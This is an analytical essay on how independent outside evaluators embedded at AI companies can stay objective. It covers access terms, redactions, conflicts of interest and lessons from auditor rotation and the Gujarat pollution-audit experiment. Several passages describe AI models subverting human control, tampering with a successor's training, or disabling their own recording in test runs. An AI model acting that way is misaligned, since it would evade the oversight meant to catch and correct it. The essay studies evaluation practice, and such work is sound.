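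So a visitor who avoids socializing with the company's staff can still get a slanted account from the company's AI model. The visitors' colleagues at METR or Redwood couldn't correct for this from outside, because they didn't have the transcripts. The simplest remedy would be to put the same questions to another developer's model, or to an openly available one running on the host's machines, and have people read the passages where the two models disagree. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its agents' private reasoning to a competitor, but an openly available model would let it keep the data on its own machines.

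### Does the home employer secure independence?

The home employer protects the researcher's income. Wijk and Cotra would have kept their METR salaries even if OpenAI had disliked all their work. METR itself doesn't seem short of money. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

METR cannot buy access. It depends on the few companies that build the most advanced models, and each decides whom to let in. During the first two visits of the Hugging Face team, METR also had a researcher in the monitoring pilot at the same company. A serious dispute over the investigation could have put the pilot at risk, and probably any later placement as well.

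Wijk and colleagues at METR write that the organization relies on strong working relationships with companies. They also knew that their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and they say both considerations influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and let any company drop out without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

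Leaving out a weak claim is good editing, and most careful writers would do the same when writing about a company they disliked. METR's high bar for disputing redactions is more worrying, because readers can't judge what it chose not to dispute. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports, and that may well be justified. But independent judgment is defined as both reaching the conclusions the evidence supports and stating them, and the pressure METR describes mostly affects how conclusions are stated. The researchers may have reached the right conclusions and then stated some of them more softly, or not at all.

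A critic in the same LessWrong thread went further and wrote that nobody could call the Hugging Face report independent in any sense, since OpenAI could redact it and withhold access to future incidents. The critic is right about OpenAI's power but overstates the case against the report. Wijk and colleagues published the list of excluded questions, the weaknesses of their method and the pressure they felt, and an organization that had simply adopted OpenAI's interests would have had little reason to include any of that. Their report is better evidence than a company's account of itself, though much weaker than an investigation that OpenAI could not refuse or edit.

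Access can affect even funding that doesn't come from AI companies. In its *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, METR calls its access to the companies' models and information unprecedented and presents Rein's time inside Anthropic as its most unusual source of evidence. Donors are right to value this access. But if they give partly because of it, a company that shuts METR out also weakens METR's case to them.

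A host could reduce this pressure by committing to several placements at once, say four over two years, with the home organization choosing the people and the dates. A blunt report after the first placement would not endanger the second. The host would still decide whether to renew after two years, so the pressure would return towards the end.

A separate problem is that a visiting researcher may hope for a job at the host company. Three weeks beside its safety team give her a very good chance to show that she is worth hiring, and people do move from the organizations around AI companies into the companies, as Carlsmith did. Nothing suggests that any of the 2026 visitors was looking for a job with the host. But a visitor who wanted one would have a reason to seem reasonable to the company, and she and her home employer might both fail to notice the effect on her report.

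The American act's duty to return wouldn't help much, because it lasts only as long as the assignment. After a three-week placement, the researcher would owe her home organization three weeks. A one-year cooling-off period before she could join the host would be a real barrier, and she could agree to hand the evaluation over to someone else if the host approached her about a job in the meantime. Some good candidates would refuse such terms, particularly if the host pays twice what they earn. The home organization would then have to offer them more money or send someone less skilled.

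## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies: the contracts of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees and let them publish what they found. Embedded evaluators are members of outside organizations who work inside an AI company to assess its models or safety practices. By late November both companies had signed agreements. Evaluators can mostly write their own conclusions under these agreements, but the companies kept control over much of the evidence.

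### From the September pledges to the first contracts

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to pace the development of its most advanced models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Reuters quotes him as saying that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Editorial control is the power to decide what an evaluation report says and what is published. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise the same day. He spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Within days OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

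These phrases leave much unspecified. A salesperson and the head of a safety team are both employees, and a company can remove the evidence for an evaluator's conclusions without changing the conclusions.

Six days later a group of evaluators tried to settle the meaning in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed at first, and more than 200 had signed by October. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for early work on AI, and David Duvenaud, who had led a team at Anthropic during his sabbatical. The chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, also signed, as did a member of METR's policy staff. Both organizations would soon embed evaluators themselves, so some signatories had an interest in good terms, but they also knew better than most people what an evaluation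 needs.

Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden attempts to work against their developers, argued for deep access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. A dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before that, for instance by tampering with its successor's training, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A day later, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators had too little access or if companies ignored their findings.

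The negotiations were harder than the pledges had suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to be giving way, at least with some evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it would comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major removals.

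On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff got company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' internal design, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. METR can tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

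METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. If a new evaluator can win more freedom by building a good working relationship, it has a reason to be agreeable at first. This is Hollander's strategy of conforming first, and it carries the same danger that the evaluator's conformity will become sincere.

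OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. California sued OpenAI that week over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general described as a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit gives OpenAI another reason to care what its evaluators publish.

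### The evaluators' conditions and the terms they got

The table compares three of the agreements with the letter's five conditions. It draws on the news reports about METR and on two announcements by evaluators, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Information about payment at OpenAI comes from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

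| The letter's condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence:** full editorial control; no company ownership, other significant business with the company, or pay that depends on findings | METR takes no fee for risk assessments and publishes without approval | OpenAI pays; Apollo reaches its own conclusions | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing; Transluce has editorial control, with restrictions |
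| **Several evaluators:** different organizations and skills, with disagreements made public | Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture | One of four, each with its own subject | One of four, each with its own subject |
| **Transparency:** public methods, findings and terms; direct contact with the board; narrow, temporary redactions | METR can describe removals and dispute them | Two public reports; Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions; a board committee sees full reports | A public report without results on internal-only models; a board committee sees the full version |
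| **Protection from retaliation:** limits on lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | METR has other funding, but Anthropic chooses its evaluators | OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable; it also pays the fee | Transluce can take disputes to the board committee |
| **Employee-like access:** the same systems, data and spaces as senior staff who assess risk, and private talks with staff | Close to this, except for model architecture and some other categories | Agreed models, periods and questions; staff whom OpenAI approves | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |

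METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to what the letter asked for, particularly on access, but no agreement in the table comes close on retaliation. The signatories wanted protection against lawsuits and funding that an angry company could not cut off. Evaluators instead got ways to complain about a redaction or a refused request, which are useful during the contract, but the company still doesn't have to sign another one. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

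The condition about several evaluators was meant partly to let readers see where evaluators disagree with one another and with the company's staff. Each company has more than one evaluator, but at Anthropic no other organization has METR's level of access. At OpenAI the four evaluators cover different subjects, so they will seldom judge the same evidence. If one team has slowly come to share its host's view of an ambiguous result, no second team will be looking at that result.

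METR's agreement with OpenAI is missing from the table because OpenAI had not settled all of it. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model repeats actions that earn a reward. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that METR can choose what to investigate within that run, and how. This is a large improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, which OpenAI had limited to seven questions. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, reported by Mother Jones, that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again.

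### A conclusion without its evidence

On 5 November, METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, an early test of editorial control at the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the evidence to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

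METR writes that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this report. That right is much broader than the categories described in the October news reports. The assessment may have run under separate terms, but outsiders should be careful about assuming that the narrower categories apply to everything METR publishes about Anthropic.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Competitors would want details of how a company uses AI to build better AI, and publishing them in a report could speed up the development that Amodei wanted to pace. An evaluator who cares about safety might remove some of these details without being asked.

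The removals are a serious problem, though, for judging METR's independence. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure what to make of it. Friendly influence is hardest to detect in such cases, because a slightly charitable reading looks like ordinary caution. Outsiders can't check the conclusion against the same evidence, so they have to trust METR.

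A second evaluator could do the check inside Anthropic. Two or three people from another organization would read the removed evidence, write down their own estimate before seeing METR's, and publish only the two estimates. If, hypothetically, METR concluded that AI made research twice as fast and the second group concluded three times, readers would learn of an important disagreement without seeing any secrets. The letter's signatories asked companies to encourage such comparisons, which would require little from Anthropic beyond a few more laptops and confidentiality agreements.

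### Apollo's four months at OpenAI

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or later models, under human control. Together they will have about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 in total for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, the assessment covers four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three.

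Fixing the claims in advance protects the evaluators a little from their surroundings, because they can't switch to an easier question once they have become friendly with the company's staff. Also fixing what would count against each claim would protect them more. Otherwise, if a model turned off its recording in 4 of 100 runs, an evaluator might call this subversion in her first week but attribute it to a badly worded instruction in her fourth month.

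The claim about use inside the company is also much easier to disprove than to confirm, because one clear case disproves it. If an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no such case, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. If OpenAI's staff had used the model a million times, that would still allow up to 1,000 cases. Apollo's access also covers only agreed models and periods, so a clean result would not be evidence about other models or periods.

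OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee not on the approved list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

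Suppose an evaluator finds the 4 runs in a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training. An engineer tells her that an earlier checkpoint turned off its recording in 20 out of 100 runs. If he is not on the list, she has to stop him and involve OpenAI. If he is on it, she can listen, but she can publish what he said only if she establishes it independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, an official statement that it is true. She could test the earlier checkpoint herself if the agreement covers it. Otherwise, she has to ask OpenAI for the attestation. If OpenAI declines, she can tell readers so and explain how this limits her conclusions.

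Attestation is useful because people in a large company often repeat things that are out of date or wrong, and the company can be held responsible for an official statement that turns out to be false. But asking for a statement may reveal who talked. Only a few people would know about the earlier checkpoint, and the engineer would realize this before speaking. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were already afraid to talk to outsiders (*The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*).

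When the evaluator writes her report, OpenAI can ask her to remove the records of the 4 runs because they are confidential, but it has promised not to ask simply because they look bad. The promise is hard to enforce because almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so a company that disliked a finding could nearly always cite confidentiality.

The right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency" gives the promise its value. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, including questions it could not assess, and how removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This is clear progress over OpenAI's summer monitoring pilot, in which visitors could not independently disclose that OpenAI had removed anything.

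An evaluator who has the right to say that a company withheld something important still has to use it, and doing so can feel like accusing people she works beside. METR has admitted to setting a high bar for disputing redactions. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, which avoids some of this difficulty. If every report included such a list, filling it in would be routine, and the company's staff would have less reason to take it personally.

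### Evaluators with other business at the company

In September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. At the time, according to Reuters, the two companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

Accenture also does business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership that included a joint business group and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt such models, so a report from Faculty that found Claude dangerous could hurt a product that Accenture's consultants recommend to clients.

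Whether this disqualifies Faculty depends on which standard is applied. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year and would survive the loss of Anthropic's business, so it could probably meet that standard. The letter's signatories set a stricter one, under which an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company. A partnership involving 30,000 people looks significant, even if it accounts for a small share of Accenture's income.

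The risk to judgment lies less with Accenture as a whole than with the people who write the report and those who decide their promotions. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports. To earn that trust, Faculty could publish the value of Accenture's work with Anthropic and bar anyone who sells Claude from influencing the evaluators' pay and promotion. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it could also approve the reports. Faculty would then have a commercial reason to be lenient, and the company it was judging could edit its reports.

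Goodfire has a different role at OpenAI, where its researchers will study what happens inside models during training, find unwanted behaviour and help to correct it. ITPro reports that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. OpenAI pays for the work. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work and is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

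That description seems fair. Helping a company repair its models is valuable, but a person who has spent weeks on a repair is badly placed to judge whether it worked. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an organization that might sell itself to OpenAI has more at stake in the relationship than its fee. The public should regard Goodfire as a useful supplier and not as one of OpenAI's overseers.

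The letter's signatories objected to payment that depends on the findings, not to fees in general. Apollo's fee from OpenAI may satisfy them, although an evaluator who hopes for a second contract can feel pressure over its findings even when its fee doesn't depend on them. Organizations that refuse money may still accept other benefits. METR takes free access and tokens from developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, and uses them for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. If a company stopped supplying them, METR would have to pay for them or do less work.

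### How far the access falls short of the promise

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly compare it with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. She wanted evaluators to hear from employees because they "tell you what you're missing". Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

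Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say on much of what evaluators examine, or let it set different terms for each evaluator. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this, but he agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI did not mention the promise and instead presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI executives had signed in September. The accord is one page long and doesn't specify how independent reviews should work, so it is much easier to satisfy.

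The critics are right about access. Transluce has an incentive to present its agreement favorably, yet it states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and its own agreement does not meet that standard either. Apollo describes the agreement as a first step, and a small organization may not have been able to get more from OpenAI.

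The companies' concern about secrets reaching rivals is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was taken, but a company deciding whether to show METR the design of an unreleased model would want to know about both incidents.

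The same information can be both a trade secret and important to safety. Anthropic told its staff not to share details of model architecture with METR because of the risk of leaks. But architecture can determine whether a model writes out its reasoning in words people can read, which much of today's monitoring depends on. An evaluator who can't learn about the design may have to take the company's word on whether its monitoring will still work on the next model.

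OpenAI also told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Companies, evaluators and governments have not agreed on a standard, but the letter's signatories pointed to a published one, AEF-1. METR, SecureBio and Transluce had already begun to use it, and Transluce will use it to describe its conditions at OpenAI. OpenAI could have adopted AEF-1, or said which parts it rejected and why.

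It is not yet clear whether this is a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, and Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide on a release. If the next agreement still has a list of approved employees, no access to Slack and a ban on results about internal models, the critics will have been right about the arrangement beyond its first few months.

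Even with full access, a small team of evaluators would have too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people with an employee's access would also have as much to read as an employee, and would spend most of their time keeping up. His firm sells security services, so he stands to gain from more testing, but the Hugging Face investigators had the same trouble with 1,300 transcripts.

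### Access and judgment are different protections

Better access weakens the company's control over information, but it does not stop an evaluator from interpreting the records as the company's staff do, and it may make this more likely.

The METR team's arrangement at Anthropic shows why. Its members have company laptops and desks, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk. An evaluator needs all of this to do the job well. But it also resembles good onboarding for a new employee, and after half a year an outsider may well say "we" when she means Anthropic.

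OpenAI's list of approved contacts may not limit this influence, even though Apollo's staff will get to know fewer people. The evaluators will spend four months talking mainly to employees the company selected, who probably include few of its internal critics. Some of the six may also already have friends at OpenAI, since Apollo has worked with the company before, including on tests of methods for preventing covert misbehaviour in models. Talking less often to a wider mix of people would probably protect their judgment better than talking often to a selected group.

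Embedded evaluators have the same financial protection as researchers on secondment, and Apollo Research's rules bar anyone with a financial interest in an organization from evaluating it.

Editorial control, the right to disclose redactions and a direct route to the board all protect an evaluator who has already reached an unwelcome conclusion and wants to publish it. Infobae reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is led by Zico Kolter and can stop a release, will see the full reports and can speak to the evaluators directly. An evaluator could therefore show the committee evidence that the public never sees, though this helps only if she still thinks the evidence is alarming.

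The terms that best protect an evaluator's conclusions are less prominent. METR can choose what to look for in OpenAI's training run, so the company's assumptions don't determine the questions. Publishing disagreements would expose an evaluator who had drifted towards the company's view, but only if two teams examined the same evidence. An evaluator's home organization could also keep two or three colleagues outside the company, where they wouldn't socialize with its staff. These colleagues could read the full report under the same confidentiality rules and challenge it before publication.

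Reuters reports that the companies considered protecting their secrets by barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but it could weaken evaluators' independent judgment, because an evaluator who sees only one company has nothing to compare it with. If that company's models turn off their recording in 4 runs out of 100 and its staff find this normal, she may come to find it normal too. An evaluator who had seen a rate of 1 in 1,000 elsewhere would ask what was wrong. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could put separate teams in the two companies and have them compare their general standards without exchanging secrets.

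## Rotating auditors and inspectors: finance, banking and nuclear power

Rotation means replacing an auditor, inspector or audit firm after a set period. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce last only weeks or months, so nobody has yet had to decide how long an evaluator may stay, but somebody will have to if AI companies keep renewing such agreements. Financial auditors, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors often deal with the same organization for years, and governments have long set time limits for many of them.

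An auditor who has worked with the same finance director for eight years probably likes him and believes his explanations. If she accepted a doubtful figure in her third year, she also can't reject it in her eighth without admitting that she should have done so earlier. A successor is more likely to question the figure, because she didn't approve it and has no loyalty to the finance director. Rotation also gives the current auditor a reason to be careful, because she knows a stranger will soon review her files.

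The same could happen with the model that turned off its recording in 4 of 100 runs. If an evaluator accepts the engineers' explanation, writes "clumsy instruction" in the file and stays for six years, she has little reason to open the file again. Someone who takes over after two years may ask why nobody reran the test with a better instruction. But the newcomer will know less about the company's tests and may spend a month on a software fault that her predecessor would have recognized at once.

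### Four systems and their time limits

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share most of the supervision of banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they have their own offices.

| Who does the checking | Who has to move | Longest stay | Who chooses the checker |
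|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors of US listed companies | The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit | 5 years, then 5 years away | The audited company |
| Auditors of EU listed companies, banks and insurers | The whole audit firm | Usually 10 years, then 4 years away | The audited company |
| US bank examiners | The individual supervisor | 5 years at the Federal Reserve and the OCC; no limit for the FDIC's large-bank case managers | The agency |
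| NRC resident inspectors | The individual inspector | 7 years at one plant | The agency |

Congress set the American limit for audit partners in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after an accounting scandal brought down the energy company Enron. The profession's own limit had been seven years. A company can still keep the same audit firm for decades, so a new lead partner usually takes over a team that knows the client well and works for a firm that wants to keep the fee. In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors, asked whether companies should also have to change firms. Companies and auditors objected, the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the board dropped the idea.

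The European Union adopted a rule, in effect since 2016, that requires companies to change audit firms after ten years. Member countries can extend the limit to 20 years if the company invites other firms to bid for the work, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. European lawmakers evidently thought that a second auditor could partly replace rotation. Individual partners must also leave the audit after at most seven years.

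The NRC's limit is longer than the limit for American audit partners, perhaps because inspectors need a long time to learn a nuclear plant and their families may have to move. The agency also bars its inspectors from owning shares in the companies it regulates. Plant operators pay most of the NRC's costs through fees, but an operator can't choose its inspector or withhold its fees because it dislikes one.

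An inspector can be on site for years and still not recognize a danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors had known about clogged air filters and acid deposits on the lid, but had not realized that these could mean serious trouble. More training might have helped, and so might a recent posting at a plant where the filters didn't clog.

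### The FDIC's case managers

After Silicon Valley Bank and other regional banks failed in 2023, GAO (2024) drew on interviews with 109 federal examiners to study how bank supervisors respond to the problems they find. It recommended that the FDIC rotate the case managers who oversee large banks, but the FDIC disagreed.

The FDIC already rotated the examiners in charge of inspecting banks but not its case managers, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. Examiners in charge at large banks had to move on, and those at small banks could not lead more than two examinations of the same bank in a row. Case managers aren't always on site, but they have a large say in what the agency does about a bank. GAO argued that rotating them would limit close relationships with the bank's management.

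Examiners also told the GAO about informal meetings that may have been improper, and about managers who overrode their assessments without consulting them. In June 2026 the GAO wrote to the FDIC's chairman about rotation again. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the rotation recommendation was one of two open recommendations the GAO described as needing "timely and focused attention".

The GAO based its case for rotation on what examiners said and on general principles of independence, not on a comparison of banks with rotated and unrotated case managers. The Federal Reserve rotates its supervisors, yet it later admitted that it had acted too slowly in supervising Silicon Valley Bank. Rotation also wouldn't stop a manager from overriding an examiner, because a new manager can do that just as easily.

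Still, the GAO was right to look beyond the people on site. An evaluation organization could replace its staff at an AI company every two years but keep the same director, who negotiates access, settles disputes over redactions and approves the final report. Over a decade, that director might become friendly with the company's head of safety, so a rotation rule should cover directors too.

### What changes when the auditor changes

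*U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) provides the best American evidence that successors notice more. It identifies changes of partner from companies' correspondence with the securities regulator. After a new partner took over, companies became more likely to discover and announce errors in their earlier accounts. They also wrote down the value of some assets. The study found no sign that new errors became less common, so the benefit seems to have come from finding old ones.

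Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used confidential regulatory data on many more American companies in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. On average, they found no decline in audit quality over a partner's term and little improvement after a new partner arrived. Familiarity may do no harm, or five years may be too short for the harm to appear. Data from this system can't show which, because the law removes partners after five years.

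*Audit partner tenure and audit quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) examines Australian audits from 1995, when partners could stay with a client as long as they liked. Partners who had been with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. But the accounts they approved didn't look worse on every measure, and companies with long-serving partners may have differed in other ways.

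In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) compared the accounts that companies in China gave their auditors with the accounts that the auditors finally approved, to find out how often auditors insisted on corrections. Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from a fresh look, and also in the departing partner's last year. Partners apparently became more careful when they knew that somebody else would soon read their files.

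Replacing a whole audit firm costs more. Italy has required it since 1975, with a limit of nine years for most of that time. According to *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015), new firms worked about 17 per cent more hours than normal in their first year while charging about 16 per cent less to win the client, though they later more than recovered the discount. The quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than afterwards, which suggests that the departing firm took useful knowledge with it.

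A second study of Italy, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016), compares the three three-year contracts that made up the nine years. Audits were best during the last contract. By then the firm knew the client well and could no longer lose a renewal by being strict. The data can't separate these explanations, but the second is important for evaluators who depend on an AI company to invite them back, because a contract that the company can't renew gives them one less reason to please it.

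American bankruptcies also point to the danger of inexperience. *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) examined 117 companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors were more likely to have given no warning if they had taken on the client only recently.

Most of these studies infer audit quality from signs such as unusual accounting adjustments, because nobody knows what a perfect audit would have found. Factory inspections offer a more direct measure, the number of violations an inspector reports. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, and fewer when the factory rather than the buyer paid for the audit. Some factories may have improved between visits, but this wouldn't explain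 why it mattered who paid.

Alternating between reviewers from two organizations can reveal more than replacing one reviewer with another from the same organization. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. They were rating the same bank, and the schedule kept either agency from choosing when to inspect it. A new examiner from the same state agency would probably have shared its more lenient standard, so the difference might have gone unnoticed.

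The evidence supports rotating individuals more than rotating firms. A new partner brings a modest benefit, and the downside is also modest because colleagues who know the client remain. A new firm starts with much less knowledge of the client, and its early work can be worse.

### The Gujarat experiment

Rotation changes who does the checking, but the client may still choose and pay that person. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the client no longer does either. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on 473 industrial plants, most of them textile plants, in two heavily polluted regions.

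Since 1996, plants like these had had to hire a private firm to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed qualified staff and had to be recertified every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. So Gujarat already had rotation, with a much shorter limit than the European Union's.

The three-year limit had not produced honest reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($510) for an audit, while a thorough one cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements. A firm that reported high pollution could expect the plant to hire another firm, and the limit did not change this, since the next firm wanted to be hired too.

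For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues put 233 of the plants, chosen at random, into a different system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors, so the plant had no control over the money. The fee in the first year was 45,000 rupees ($960), whatever the auditor found.
- Engineers from other institutions repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' visits, typically about six days later.
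- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers also had some of those audits repeated, to compare what the auditors reported with what other engineers measured soon afterwards.

The clearest sign of false reporting was the number of readings just under the legal limit. This table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

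| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

The share of readings in this convenient range was 54 percentage points too high when plants hired their own auditors and 25 points too high under the new system, so false reporting fell a great deal but didn't disappear. In the version of the study published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

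Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the journal version also compares each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other. A firm's reports were more accurate for plants that had not hired it. The firms did not need better character or new technical skills to report honestly, since they could already do so for one plant while misreporting another.

The experiment can't show which change had the most effect. Random assignment, central payment, repeat visits and a fee nearly twice the usual price all began together, and the bonus followed a year later. A company that copied only the random assignment might benefit much less. The second part of the project doubled government inspections at some plants from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited those plants for more violations, but in the preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly.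 Duflo and colleagues think this was because a citation was still several steps from a punishment. More visits to an AI company might also achieve little if nobody can delay a release because of what the visitors find.

Gujarat's regulator approved a reform based on the experiment in 2012, according to 3ie (2019), which funds such evaluations and had supported this one. The reform included random assignment, a set fee and repeat checks by academic experts. The regulator put it into effect in January 2015, as the research network J-PAL also reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

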